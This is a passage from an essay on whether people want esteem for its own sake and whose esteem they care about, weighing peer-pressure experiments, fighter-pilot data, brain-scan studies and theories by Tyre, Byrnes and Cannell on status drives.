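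Postlewaite accepts that people may have evolved some concern for rank, but he prefers to leave it out of the utility function, the formula economists use to represent what a person wants. He argues that a theory predicts nothing if economists can add whatever desire they need to it. He also thinks evolution is unlikely to have determined which things earn people rank, such as an advanced university degree.

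He distinguishes "deep" preferences from "reduced-form" ones, which take into account how other people will respond. His deep preference is to stay at home and watch Oprah Winfrey, but his reduced-form preference is to go to work, because his employer pays him only if he does. If economists treated the concern for rank as deep when it was reduced-form, they would fail to predict how it changes when, for example, a new tax alters the distribution of wealth. This is a good reason to build models his way, but it isn't evidence that people don't want esteem for its own sake.

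### When esteem stops paying

The best way to separate the two accounts would be to see whether people still want esteem when it no longer brings anything else. Suppose Ruth's hospital begins to set pay by length of service and promote by lottery, and she no longer needs her two senior colleagues' help. If she wanted their esteem only for her career, she should stop caring about it once she understands the new rules, but if she wanted it for its own sake, their contempt should still hurt. Huberman and colleagues' game lasted only one session, too short to show whether a desire for esteem would survive years without reward.

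Even if Ruth went on caring, her desire might not be inborn. Postlewaite suggests that parents who care only about how much their children will consume may still bring them up to want rank, in case the children prefer leisure or don't notice that rank would let them consume more. The children then grow up wanting rank for itself. If parents instil the desire, it should fade in later generations once rank no longer raises consumption, because parents will have no reason to instil it. An inborn desire should persist, though people might seek rank in something else. Ruth would want esteem for its own sake either way, so the origin of her desire makes little difference to whether her own desire is stable.

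An observer can also easily mistake another motive for a desire for esteem. Postlewaite imagines two people with identical preferences, one of whom has richer friends. Those friends choose expensive restaurants and split the bill evenly, so the one with richer friends works longer hours to pay her share. An onlooker might think she is trying to impress her friends, but she only wants to have dinner with them.

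### Admiration and acceptance

People might also want esteem as a means to being accepted. Leary and Gabriel (2022) argue in *The relentless pursuit of acceptance and belonging* that people have a fundamental motive to be accepted by individuals and to belong to groups. People want "relational value", the degree to which others value having a relationship with them. On this view, people often try to achieve things, look attractive or acquire resources because doing so makes others want them around. Leary accordingly thinks of self-esteem as a gauge of acceptance. Self-esteem falls when others seem to value us less as friends, partners or group members. On a rival account, self-esteem tracks a person's rank.

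Some of the best evidence that rank matters comes from a 2001 experiment by Leary himself and two colleagues, which Anderson and colleagues describe. The experimenters gave participants false reports of how many people in their group had chosen them as leader and how many had chosen them as a member. Both reports affected self-esteem, and the leadership report still had an effect after the researchers controlled for how accepted participants felt. Similarly, a study of school pupils found that pupils' respect and influence among their classmates predicted their self-esteem, even after controlling for how much the classmates liked spending time with them.

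People also seek liking and status in different ways. When experimenters told participants to make a partner like them, the participants smiled, agreed and paid compliments, but didn't advertise their abilities. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the desire for status isn't merely a by-product of the need to belong. The evidence supports this, but not conclusively, because a person chosen as leader may infer that the group would be sorry to lose her, and asking how accepted she feels may not fully capture this.

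The difference between admiration and acceptance matters when someone changes groups. Leary and Gabriel note that one relationship can partly replace another. People with a new partner often see less of their friends, and soldiers may form bonds that stand in for their families. But the replacement is rarely complete, and people like to keep in touch with old friends who no longer do anything for them. If Ruth misses the netball team at thirty-five, she may miss belonging to it without caring whether her teammates admire her. A researcher who asked only whether she missed the team could wrongly take her answer as evidence for the fixed-group reading.

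## What happens when the audience changes

Ruth was older, better paid and better qualified when she joined the laboratory than when she left the netball team. If the team's opinion no longer mattered to her, any of those changes might have been the cause. A better test changes only who sees or judges what a person does. The three readings then differ on whether her present group, her old one or only people she respects should influence her.

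### The same students in different classrooms

In *How Does Peer Pressure Affect Educational Investments?*, the economists Bursztyn and Jensen (2015) offered 825 students a free online course to prepare for the SAT, an American university admissions test. Most of the students were sixteen or seventeen, and they came from 26 classrooms at four high schools in a poor area of Los Angeles. Half of them got a sign-up form that promised to keep their decision private from everyone, "including" the other students in the room. The other half got a form that promised to keep it private from everyone "except" the other students in the room. The forms were otherwise identical, and the researchers never revealed anyone's decision.

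In ordinary classes, 72% of students signed up for the course when their decision was private and 61% when they thought their classmates would know. In honours classes, which are more demanding, the figures were 92% and 93%. This difference between the classes could have many causes. For example, honours students may value the course more than other students do, or care less about privacy.

But 343 of the students took one to three honours classes and spent the rest of the day in ordinary ones. Their timetable determined which classmates they were sitting with when the researchers arrived. Bursztyn and Jensen compared only students who took the same number of honours classes, so those surveyed in an honours class should have been much like those surveyed in an ordinary one.

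When the decision was private, about 85% of these students signed up in ordinary classes and 86% in honours classes, so the room made almost no difference to what they chose for themselves. When their classmates would know, sign-up was about 15 percentage points lower in ordinary classes and about 8 points higher in honours classes. The fall is statistically solid, but the rise is only marginally significant. (In an earlier working paper, Bursztyn and Jensen gave an effect of 25 points in each direction for students with two honours classes. The published estimates use a larger group and are safer.)

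In both honours and ordinary classes, the students' choices moved towards what was normal in that class. Among their classmates, 65% of those who took no honours classes signed up in private, compared with all of those who took only honours classes. The effect in ordinary classes came mostly from students who said it was important to be popular. Their sign-up rate was 20 points lower when classmates would know. Among students who cared less about popularity, it was only 4 points lower, which could easily be chance.

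A student's audience weights may stay the same all day even if she makes different choices in different classes. Suppose she gives her honours classmates and her other classmates a weight of 0.5 each, and that signing up would gain her 2 units of esteem from the first group and lose her 4 from the second. In an honours class, only the honours students will find out, so signing up is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. In an ordinary class, only the other students will find out, so it is worth 0.5 × (−4) = −2. Her choice changes because different people can see it. The experiment therefore suggests that a person can seek the approval of several audiences during the same period of her life, but it can't show whether she gives an audience less weight when she leaves the room.

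Honours classmates did not have the larger effect, which might seem to count against the admired-judge reading, since they presumably know more about getting into university. But they could raise the rate by at most 14 points, because it was already 86% in private. Nobody asked the students whose judgement they respected, either. A girl might value her ordinary classmates' judgement of who is good company even if she thinks they are poor judges of exam preparation.

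Comparison with classmates can't easily explain the result, because the form revealed a decision rather than a score, and students with either form had the same classmates. Practical consequences are harder to rule out. Bursztyn and Jensen count teasing and ostracism among the penalties students may fear, and someone can dread a bully's mockery without wanting his esteem. The students did give up something valuable, though. Those the researchers later surveyed at one school guessed that the course was worth $260.

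The same paper describes what happened when a company added a public leaderboard to its software for remedial English and maths. The software had previously told students privately whether their answers were right. In September 2011 it began to display the names of the top three scorers in each class, in each school and among all users. Across the more than 5,000 students in Bursztyn and Jensen's data, the number of correct answers fell by 24%. Among students who had been in the top quarter of their class, it fell by 40%, starting on the first day, while the weakest students improved slightly. The top students were nearly as accurate as before but attempted fewer questions, even at home.

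The company meant the leaderboard to motivate students, but many of them apparently didn't want these classmates to see them near the top. Students also began to see their own rank the day the leaderboard was introduced, so comparing themselves with others may have played some part. Still, anyone who wanted a high rank for its own sake should have worked harder.

### Two ladders

Researchers often measure a person's standing by showing them a drawing of a ten-rung ladder and asking where they would place themselves. *Examining Parents' Assessments of Objective and Subjective Social Status* (Gage-Bouchard and Devine, 2014) gives the wording of the two standard questions, which together make up the MacArthur Scale of Subjective Social Status.

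On the national ladder, Americans mark where they stand in the United States. The people with the most money, the most education and the most respected jobs are at the top, and those with the least are at the bottom. On the community ladder, they mark where they stand in their community. The instructions tell them to define "community" in "whatever way is most meaningful to you", and don't specify what gives people high standing there. A cleaner who left school at sixteen but runs half the activities at her church might choose the third rung on the national ladder and the eighth on the community one.

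In a survey of adults in Taiwan, respondents placed themselves on average 0.4 rungs higher on a ladder of standing in their community than on one for the country. *Subjective Social Status and Well-Being* (2015) describes a statistical analysis in which people's judgements of their standing fell into two clusters, comparisons with distant groups and comparisons with nearby ones. But the community and country ladders aren't independent. Gage-Bouchard and Devine gave both to 76 parents and other carers of children with cancer, and those with more income, education and savings tended to place themselves higher on each.

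The community question has the same ambiguity as "my group". If Ruth chooses the seventh rung both before and after she moves to another city, she may have equal standing in the two places, or she may still be thinking of the old one. A husband and wife can also have different communities in mind, which might be why the couples among the carers disagreed by an average of 1.56 rungs about their place in the community but only 1.25 about their place in the country. A researcher could ask respondents which community they meant, but would also have to ask whether they care what its members think of them. Both ladders measure where people think they rank without identifying their audience.

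### From classmates to colleagues

Dozens of studies have found only a weak link between socioeconomic status and wellbeing, according to the abstract of *The Local-Ladder Effect* (*Psychological Science*, 2012). *Beggars do not Envy Millionaires*, a handbook chapter, calls the link small to moderate and considers two explanations for it, that money meets people's needs and that people compare themselves with others. The chapter's title comes from Bertrand Russell, who thought that beggars envy more successful beggars.

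*The Local Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the 2012 paper, describes four studies that compared socioeconomic status with the respect people have in their face-to-face groups. One study covered 80 members of 12 student groups, such as sororities and officer-training units. The researchers measured standing by combining members' ratings of one another, their ratings of themselves and the number of leadership posts they had held. Members whose standing was one standard deviation higher were about 0.35 standard deviations happier. The corresponding figure for family income relative to the group was 0.02, effectively zero.

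The pattern was similar among 315 American adults who rated the respect they had in their three most important groups. However, once the researchers controlled for how accepted people felt in those groups, the link between respect and wellbeing was no longer statistically significant. The researchers take this to mean that respect makes people happier partly by making them feel accepted. The result is also consistent with people mainly wanting acceptance.

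Another of the four studies was the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people felt happier after imagining someone whom others barely respected. Imagining someone with little money, education or job status did not make its 228 participants happier. But the participants' audiences stayed the same, so the experiment shows an effect of comparison, not of audience.

The business students from the previous section changed audiences when they graduated. The researchers surveyed 156 of them a month before graduation and 116 of those again nine months after it. By then, respect at work strongly predicted wellbeing, even after controlling for income and for how happy the graduates had been as students. Their earlier respect among classmates did not improve the prediction. In one version of the analysis, the coefficient was 0.37 for respect at work and −0.08 for respect among classmates, which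 was too small to distinguish from zero.

That result seems to count against the fixed-group reading, but not decisively, because the researchers measured the classmates' respect only before graduation, and the fixed-group reading concerns what old classmates think now. A graduate whose classmates now despised him would have had the same score as one whose classmates still admired him. The analysis also controlled for earlier wellbeing. If the classmates' respect had already made a student happier before he graduated, and he stayed happier because of it, the control would have absorbed much of the effect.

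The graduates also rated their own status, and people in good spirits may overestimate how much their colleagues admire them. In the survey of American adults, people who reported high status in one group tended to report it in their others, which could mean that they were widely admired or just confident. Higher pay seems an unlikely explanation, because the graduates' new household income didn't predict their wellbeing, but other practical benefits of a better job might explain the result. In a stronger study, researchers would ask both the old classmates and the new colleagues what they thought of each graduate, and tell the graduate only some of the answers.

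### Approval from strangers in photographs

An audience can also change within seconds. Hughes, Leong and colleagues (2018), in *Wanting to like*, photographed 22 single heterosexual male students and told them that women at other study sites would rate their pictures. About a week later, each man lay in a brain scanner and rated how attracted he was to women in photographs, on a scale from 1 to 7. After most of his ratings, he saw the score that the woman had supposedly given him. A computer had generated these scores at random.

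Hughes and colleagues looked at activity in brain areas that respond to rewards such as food and money, including the ventral striatum. Activity there rose with the score a woman appeared to give a man, but only when he was attracted to her. A few minutes later, the men rated all the photographs again. A high score raised a man's rating of a woman he had liked and further lowered his rating of one he hadn't.

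None of the women belonged to any of the men's past or present groups, so the fixed-group and current-group readings don't explain why approval from some women had a greater effect. The admired-judge reading comes closer, because it makes the value of praise depend on what a person thinks of whoever gives it. But that reading is about respect for the giver's judgement, and a man may long for a beautiful woman's approval even if he thinks she is a hopeless judge of men.

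The men got no information about how other men had scored, so comparison is an unlikely explanation. They might have hoped to meet the women, although Hughes and colleagues don't mention any such prospect. The researchers suggest that people value approval to the extent that it brings them closer to those they like, in which case the men wanted connection more than esteem. A study of 22 young men and one kind of approval can't support much generalisation. Activity in a reward area is also only indirect evidence of wanting. Nobody asked the men to give up anything for a high score, whereas the Los Angeles students gave up the course.

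### When a former comrade becomes famous

The best evidence that a past group still affects people comes from German fighter pilots in the Second World War. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,081 pilots who had each claimed at least one aerial victory. Pilots flew in squadrons of about a dozen and often transferred between them, so over time they had many former comrades flying elsewhere.

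The German armed forces issued a daily bulletin by radio and in the newspapers. It rarely praised anyone by name. Of the 18 million men who served, only about 1,200 were mentioned, including 60 fighter pilots. Ager and colleagues studied how a mention affected the honoured man's former squadron mates. They left out his current ones, because pilots in the same squadron fly in the same weather against the same enemy and tend to do well or badly together.

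Pilots who had a former comrade named in the bulletin at some point normally shot down 0.7 aircraft a month and had a 2.7% monthly risk of death. In a month when the bulletin named a former comrade, they shot down 1.4, and the risk rose to 4.1%. Part of this increase arose because mentions tended to come in months of heavy fighting. After controlling for the month, squadron, aircraft type and the pilot's own record, Ager and colleagues still found that pilots shot down about 0.4 more aircraft in a month when a former comrade was named. Their risk of disappearing from the records, which in most cases meant death, was about 75% higher.

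Walter Schuck, for example, had not flown with Franz Doerr for 20 months when the bulletin praised Doerr in June 1944. Schuck had shot down 8, 11 and 10 aircraft in the preceding three months, and he shot down 30 in June.

Successful pilots and their former comrades might have improved together anyway, so the researchers also looked at the former comrades of pilots with similar recent records whom the bulletin could have named but didn't. These men showed no such reaction. In the six months after a real mention, the honoured pilot's former comrades shot down about 0.3 more aircraft a month than this comparison group did. Flight logbooks show that pilots flew more combat missions after a former comrade's mention and ran a higher risk on each day of combat. The best pilots mostly raised their scores, while average ones were more likely to die.

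Material rewards explain this poorly. Promotion and leave may have depended on a pilot's rank in the whole air force, but any successful pilot's fame would have threatened that rank, whether or not the two men had served together. Pilots did react somewhat to mentions of strangers, and the figures above for the controlled analysis show how much more they reacted to mentions of men they had served with. The number of mentions was not fixed, so one man's mention did not reduce another's chance of getting one.

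It is less clear that the pilots wanted their old squadron's esteem. If they did, the effect should have been greater when a pilot and the honoured man had more former comrades in common, because more people could have compared the two. Ager and colleagues found no such pattern. Pilots also didn't react especially strongly to mentions of men from their home region unless they had served with them, so they were probably not worried about their reputation at home. The researchers conclude that the motive was personal rivalry, in which a pilot felt he had fallen behind someone he knew, even though hardly anyone else would notice.

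The pilots' writings and actions support this. Heinz Knoke, who had transferred to the west, recorded in his diary how many aircraft his former comrades had shot down in the east, and regretted that he had not stayed with "the old gang". During the Battle of Britain, Werner Mölders agreed to attend three days of meetings in Berlin only if his rival Adolf Galland was grounded for the same number of days.

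So the former squadron was still a comparison group, but it may no longer have been an audience. The tests can't rule out that the honoured man himself was an audience, since a pilot might have wanted his respect more now that he was famous. The pilots had also left their group much less completely than Ruth left the netball team. They were still in the same air force, doing the same job, and could expect to meet old comrades again.

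### How the readings fare

A result is evidence for or against an interpretation only if the audience caused it, so the table lists other possible causes.

| | Could comparison explain it? | Could practical consequences explain it? | Fixed-group | Current-group | Admired-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in two kinds of class (Bursztyn and Jensen) | Unlikely | Yes, if they feared teasing | Fits, if both groups keep their weight | Fits | Not tested, because nobody measured respect |
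| Business graduates (Anderson, Kraus and colleagues) | Partly | Partly | Not tested, because nobody measured the old group's later opinion | Fits | Not tested |
| Men in the scanner (Hughes and colleagues) | Unlikely | Only if they hoped to meet the women | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it | Fits, if liking can stand in for respect |
| Fighter pilots (Ager and colleagues) | Yes, and probably does | Unlikely | Fits, if they wanted the old squadron's esteem | Doesn't explain the extra reaction | Fits, if they wanted the famous man's respect |

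The current-group reading explains the graduates best. It explains the honours students less well than it seems to, because they belonged to both groups all day and only their audience changed. The reading could cover them if it defined a person's group as whoever can see her, but that would imply that a stranger on a train matters as much as a colleague.

These results weigh most against the view that people care about the esteem of only one group throughout their lives. The graduates' happiness was correlated with the respect of people whom most of them had probably known for less than a year. The classroom experiment would also be strong evidence against that view if the 8-point rise in honours classes were certain. Because it isn't, a sceptic could say that the students cared only about their classmates in non-honours classes. The results don't rule out a milder version of the view, in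 which people acquire new audiences without losing the old ones, because none of the studies measured how people react to the present opinion of a group they have left.

The results for the graduates suggest that *b*, the constant in Priya's case for the effect of present membership, is above zero. The brain scans suggest that what a person thinks of the judge matters too, but they measured liking, whereas *c* stands for respect. The pilots would show that *a*, the effect of original attachment, is above zero only if they competed because they wanted their old comrades' good opinion. If they didn't, a group may still set the standard by which someone measures herself long after she stops wanting its approval. Ruth, for example, might not care what the newspaper editors think of her and still stay late at the laboratory the week one of them wins a prize.

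## How one drive could attach to many audiences

Ruth's distant ancestors had no netball teams, student newspapers or hospital laboratories, so she can't have inherited a specific desire for the esteem of these groups. If she inherited a desire for esteem, it must be able to attach to audiences that didn't exist when it evolved. The business graduates apparently came to care about new colleagues' respect within nine months, but a survey can't show how the brain does this.

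### Status as an inherited goal

Eli Tyre's *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, a post on the forum LessWrong, came out of a debate about AI. People who worry that AI systems won't pursue the goals their designers intend often cite evolution as a warning, because natural selection favoured whatever spread a person's genes, yet it produced people who enjoy sex and use condoms. Tyre thought status was a counterexample. The marks of high status vary between cultures, and may be money, military success or technical skill. People nonetheless learn the local ones, and some spend decades pursuing prestige through careers that no early human could have imagined.

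Commenters objected that this was not a success for evolution, because evolution had favoured the spread of genes, not the pursuit of status. Tyre later called his post "badly written" and agreed that evolution had failed to make people pursue the spread of their genes. He added that his argument doesn't imply that giving AI the right goals is easy.

Tyre's restated, narrower claim is that evolution managed to connect people's planning to an abstract concept. Some people had argued that evolution can only make us want things close to the senses, such as sweet tastes and orgasms, because it can't target an abstract idea that each person has yet to learn. Tyre thinks much of male sexual attraction does work that way, since a man who finds a woman beautiful doesn't stop when he hears she is infertile. But Tyre couldn't list any sights or sounds that people want as marks of status regardless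 of what others think of them. People even work for a reputation on internet forums where nobody sees anybody's face.

If Tyre is right, Ruth has had the same desire for status since she was fifteen, and the team, the editors and the laboratory were three ways of satisfying it.

### The circuit Byrnes proposes

Steven Byrnes studies the brain for clues about how to make brain-like AI safe. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposes a circuit that would make people want others' good opinion even if evolution hadn't given them a concept of status.

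Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns, which includes the cortex, and a part whose workings the genes specify, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part issues the rewards that make it feel good to eat when hungry. But it doesn't understand language or know who anyone is. If a colleague tells Ruth that one of her seniors admires her work, her cortex represents the news in patterns that she has learned during her life, and her genes can't have labelled those patterns in advance. So the inherited part has to reward the right thoughts without understanding them. Byrnes suggests that it does so in four steps:

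1. Simple inborn detectors respond to a human face, voice or way of walking, and signal that Ruth is attending to another person.
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal draws her attention away from her own bodily feelings. Her brain's model of feelings settles on whatever feeling she associates with the other person. A circuit that has learned from her own case what pleasure and displeasure are like can then detect them in someone else.
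3. A setting that runs from friend to enemy determines how she reacts. A friend's pleasure feels good to her, and an enemy's pleasure feels bad.
4. A brief jump in bodily arousal strengthens the reaction when the encounter feels important. Byrnes feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but he reacts more strongly to his boss's feelings because more is at stake.

These steps would make Ruth care whether her friends are happy, but not yet whether they admire her. Byrnes attributes the wish to be admired to the timing of the reward. The circuit responds especially strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face her or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is almost always thinking about her. So she tends to get the reward when a friend feels good about her in particular, and she learns to want that. Byrnes now calls this part of the drive Approval Reward. He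 thinks it also makes people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they like or admire.

The theory could explain why some people crave admiration without being especially kind. Someone who hardly reacts to a voice across the room, but does react to eye contact, will mostly get the reward when other people are thinking about her. She will then learn to want their admiration more than their happiness. Byrnes predicts that thrill-seekers and others with low arousal will tend to be like this, though he hasn't checked.

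The circuit is a hypothesis, and nobody has identified the groups of neurons it requires. Byrnes suspects that the friend-or-enemy setting depends on two small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do. He is confident that animals have inborn detectors for their own species and that learning extends the reactions they produce. He is much less sure of the circuit as a whole, and calls his examples of social instincts "oversimplified at best". The theory fits the study in which men's reward areas responded only to approval from women they found attractive, but that study couldn't show which cells were responsible. Byrnes suggests that researchers could find the brainstem's face detector, trace the cells it sends signals to, and study those one by one.

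### Imagined audiences

According to Byrnes, the detectors only start the process, so this theory can also apply to Tyre's internet forums, even though nobody there has a face to detect. A person who fears spiders gets nervous when she sees one, but also when somebody tells her one is behind her, because her brain has learned to connect the idea with the reaction. In the same way, a friendly comment from a stranger online can produce the reward by making her think of somebody who is pleased with her.

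Even imagined approval may trigger the reward. Byrnes thinks most people check how they would look to others many times a day, perhaps 10,000 by his guess, and get a faint version of the reward each time. He thinks this is often what pride is. For example, a boy whose friends like baggy jeans enjoys wearing his even when he is alone, because at the back of his mind he imagines his friends looking at them. Byrnes noticed that when someone important to him praises one of his blog posts, he immediately wants to reread it. He thinks he is imagining that person liking each paragraph as they read.

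An imagined audience could explain why Ruth rechecks a result at midnight when neither of her seniors will ever know. Being certain that nobody will find out may not remove the feeling immediately. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which can make a person anxious even though she knows the spider can't get out. He expects the effect on behaviour to be small in some cases, and thinks people often break norms when they are sure of getting away with it.

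This gives the fixed-group reading a possible mechanism. If Ruth still pictured the newspaper editors reading her reports, their imagined approval could reward her years after she last heard from them. But that would depend on her habits of imagination and wouldn't require an inborn attachment to the first group she joined.

### A constant drive with changing weights

Without the neuroscience, Byrnes's proposal comes to roughly this:

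reward = friendliness × importance × how the other person seems to feel about me

Friendliness can run from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and importance from 0 to 1. An audience's weight is its friendliness multiplied by its importance. Byrnes gives no numbers, but we can easily choose some that produce the weights Priya gave her friends and teachers when deciding between the guitar and the maths prize.

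| | Friendliness | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends, when Priya is fourteen | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Teachers, when she is fourteen | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Friends, when she is seventeen | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Teachers, when she is seventeen | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Priya likes her old friends as much at seventeen as she did at fourteen. Their admiration carries less weight with her only because they are at another college and little now depends on what happens between them. Her teachers' admiration carries more weight because she has come to like them more and sees them every afternoon. The rule that turns friendliness and importance into a weight hasn't changed, so her drive is constant even though she now wants different people's admiration.

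The rule contains no term for group membership or for respect. Either affects the weights only if it makes people seem friendlier or more important. Byrnes used to give respect, or something close to it, a larger role. His earlier essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, proposed that we want people's admiration in proportion to how much we like or admire them. A note he added in June 2026 advises readers to skip most of that essay. He now thinks the desire depends on how high the stakes feel. For example, his nine-year-old son would do almost anything to make his parents laugh, but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. Even a person's height may have an effect, because an encounter with someone who could beat us in a fight is important.

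So Byrnes's theory conflicts with the admired-judge reading. Suppose again that the hospital replaces Ruth's two seniors with two friendly but incompetent people. If they decide who works at Christmas, encounters with them will feel important to her, and Byrnes's theory predicts that she will want their good opinion even though she thinks little of their judgement. If they have no power over her and she finds them dull, it predicts she won't care much, even though they belong to her group. The current-group reading agrees with Byrnes's theory only in the first case, and the admired-judge reading only in the second.

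But Byrnes points out that respect and importance usually go together. If Ruth admires someone, their rejection can hurt her, which makes the encounter important, and an encounter that feels important may lead her to admire the other person more. Most everyday examples therefore can't show which of the two determines how much an audience's opinion matters.

### How people change the weights

On this theory, disapproval from a friend is unpleasant, but a person can make it less unpleasant without changing the friend's mind. According to Byrnes, the person can ignore the friend or avoid thinking of him as someone who is looking at her. She can also decide that he is an enemy or that he doesn't matter, or persuade herself that he approves of her after all.

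Suppose Priya's teachers think badly of her latest proof, and their feeling about her is −5. With a weight of 0.8, this lowers her reward by 4 units. If she decides that they are unimportant, and their importance falls from 1.0 to 0.25, their disapproval of the same proof lowers her reward by only 1. If she instead comes to see them as enemies, with a friendliness of −0.8, their disapproval of the same proof adds 4 units, and she starts to enjoy annoying them.

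She might also leave. Byrnes says that if his friends disapproved of his interests, he would probably stop discussing them with those friends, and might eventually lose touch and find new friends who thought the interests were cool. He would have joined the new group because its esteem was available. An observer who met him afterwards would see that he wanted his current group's esteem, and the usual explanation would be, wrongly, that he had started to value it because he belonged to the group.

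Powerful people can do this more easily than others because they choose who surrounds them, and it is pleasant to choose people who approve. Their subordinates have the same drive, so they want the approval of someone important and may become flatterers even if they weren't before. Byrnes considers himself unusually frank, but the few times he has talked to famous people he admires, he has felt a strong pull to please them.

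It is hard to explain why a man who can dismiss any of his courtiers would surround himself with flatterers. He has little at stake when he talks to one of them, so if importance multiplies the reward, their praise should give him little, and he should prefer the company of his equals. Perhaps eye contact and a room full of attentive faces are arousing enough by themselves. Or perhaps he keeps flatterers around mainly to avoid criticism, since a rival or an independent adviser could make him feel much worse than a courtier could make him feel good.

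### Whether Bob wants one thing or two

Tyre and Byrnes agree that people seek status in all sorts of settings, but they disagree about whether one concept connects these efforts. Byrnes imagines a boy called Bob, who wants to sit at the popular table at lunch and dreams at dinner of being a film star. An onlooker can see that both would bring him status, but Bob may never have noticed any connection. When he pictures either future, the inherited part of his brain marks it as desirable. Byrnes compares Bob to a caveman whose people think of eating meat and eating vegetables as unrelated activities, as we think of eating and dancing. The caveman can get hungry and plan both kinds of meal without a concept of eating.

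Tyre replied that he didn't mean a concept people could put into words. He thought because people steer towards prestige in so many forms, something in their planning must represent what those forms have in common. But he accepted that a collection of narrower adaptations might produce the same behaviour, and that this should be the default assumption.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "concept". Byrnes points out that it can mean something a particular brain represents, or a pattern in the world that can exist without anybody representing it. Bob's behaviour can follow such a pattern even if his brain doesn't represent it. That weakens Tyre's argument, because either account would predict the consistency he describes.

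On Byrnes's account, Bob has one drive and two desires. A commenter on Tyre's post reached a similar conclusion by separating four claims that Tyre had treated as one: that people can have motives that depend on their understanding of the world, that they can plan years ahead, that their motives in some area serve a unified purpose, and that this purpose matches a target someone could specify independently. The commenter thought Tyre had given evidence only for the first two, which are also true of people who plan to have children. Whether Ruth has wanted one thing all along is a question about the third, and her successful pursuit of three audiences can't answer it.

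Byrnes also disagrees with people who think prestige is always the goal. When he brings his friend Zoe good news, they would say he wants her to think more highly of him in future. He thinks her immediate pleasure is itself the reward, and any gain in prestige is a by-product. He considers this a minor dispute because both theories predict nearly the same behaviour. Their predictions should differ, though, when approval can't last. Suppose Zoe has lost her memory and will forget by evening who told her the news. On Byrnes's theory, he should still want to tell her himself, whereas if he wanted only lasting prestige, he shouldn't mind if a nurse told her instead.

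### Drawing the target round the arrow

Tyre raised the worry that his own argument may be circular. Perhaps "status" is our name for whichever social goals people have kept pursuing in every culture. If so, it is no surprise that people pursue status everywhere.

One reviewer of the post argued that this is roughly what happened. Genes gave people certain tendencies, and people then formed an idea of human status to describe the results. If the genes had been different, we would have called something else status. Being groomed is a mark of status in some other primates, but the reviewer didn't start seeking out grooming when he learned this. So humans don't pursue status in a sense that covers all animals.

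Another critic made the objection with an everyday example. A man can spend the evening with his friends or working on a project. If he sees his friends, someone can say he was improving his standing with them, and if he works, that he was trying to get promoted. The critic argued that an explanation that fits both choices couldn't have predicted either. A defender replied that the theory still rules out a lot, because most things the man could do that evening would leave his status unchanged or lower it, and the theory predicts that he will tend to do one of the few that would raise it.

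Like the three readings, that reply works only if its target can be identified without looking at what people pursue. This is possible within a single group. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) describes models in which a person's rank depends on the group's shared view of how much status each member deserves. A researcher could identify the target by asking Ruth's colleagues what they admire before observing what she does.

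But the researcher still doesn't know which group to ask. Some people put enormous effort into a video game character and very little into their jobs, and the researcher couldn't predict from the idea of status that they would try to impress other players rather than their colleagues.

Byrnes's theory could do better, because it predicts which audiences will matter. Arousal widens the pupils within about a second, so a researcher could measure how strongly Ruth reacts to each of twenty acquaintances, and later see whose praise she will give up a free evening for. Among those she regards as friends, the ones who widen her pupils most should matter most, even when she respects others more. The test would be demanding but imperfect, since an encounter may feel important to her because she wants the other person's approval. No one yet knows how to measure the friend-or-enemy setting in the brain,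 either. Byrnes also suspects that there may be no definite answer to whether the drive is aimed at status or only at something that overlaps with it.

### Status as influence over the future

Jacob Cannell thinks that people have no inborn drive for status at all. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that most human drives, including those for knowledge, status and even fun, come from a more general one for "empowerment", or influence over the future. The idea has a mathematical definition that goes back to a 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues. An agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information that its actions could carry into its own later observations or, in another version, into the later state of the world:

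empowerment = maximum of *I*(actions; later state)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm to base 2 of the number of situations the agent can bring about. Suppose Ruth, when new to the laboratory, can decide only whether to take her break in the morning or the afternoon. She can bring about two situations, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If her seniors come to respect her and also let her choose which of four projects to work on, she can bring about eight situations, and her empowerment is 3 bits.

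Researchers have given artificial agents approximations of this goal and nothing else, and the agents have learned to walk, open doors and escape from predators. Cannell argues that when an agent lives among others, much of its control over the future depends on them, so it will seek status as a means to that control. He thinks children learn this very early. A baby learns to influence what its parents believe by the same process through which it learns to control its limbs, because their beliefs greatly affect what happens to it. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction and for the love and empathy that bind people to family and allies.

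This differs from the argument that people want esteem for the sake of money or mates. The child in Cannell's account isn't seeking any particular good, and needn't be aware of wanting influence. By the time she is an adult, the habit may be so old that she seems to want esteem for its own sake.

Byrnes accepts in *Social status part 2/2* that people have an obvious practical reason to want to lead, since leaders get more of what they want. But he thinks people also have an inborn drive. He argues that children want to be admired from an early age and that people keep wanting it even when it brings them nothing. He also thinks that how much people care about status depends partly on their genes and has little to do with intelligence, which would be odd if they cared only because they had worked out that status was useful. Cannell replies that genes could have this effect indirectly, for example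 by making some children more curious about the world and so less concerned with status. Neither offers measurements that would settle the question.

Byrnes also argues from how brains learn. He thinks people do something either because a reward has regularly followed it within about a second, or because they have a further goal consciously in mind. People who enjoy a compliment aren't usually thinking about its long-term benefits, so he concludes that the compliment must be rewarding in itself. He also doubts that a baby could work out what will give it influence later. He points out that newborn bats constantly flap their arms and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Cannell replies that a baby needs only a rough estimate based on what it knows so far, and that bats and humans behave differently because their arms are different.

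Both theories predict that people will care more about the esteem of the powerful, so it is hard to tell which is right by looking at whose esteem people want. Their predictions differ when esteem gives a person no influence. The men who gave up part of their chance of winning $20 for applause gained little control over anything, because the players who applauded them then dispersed. This fits Byrnes's theory better, unless the men were acting out of habit.

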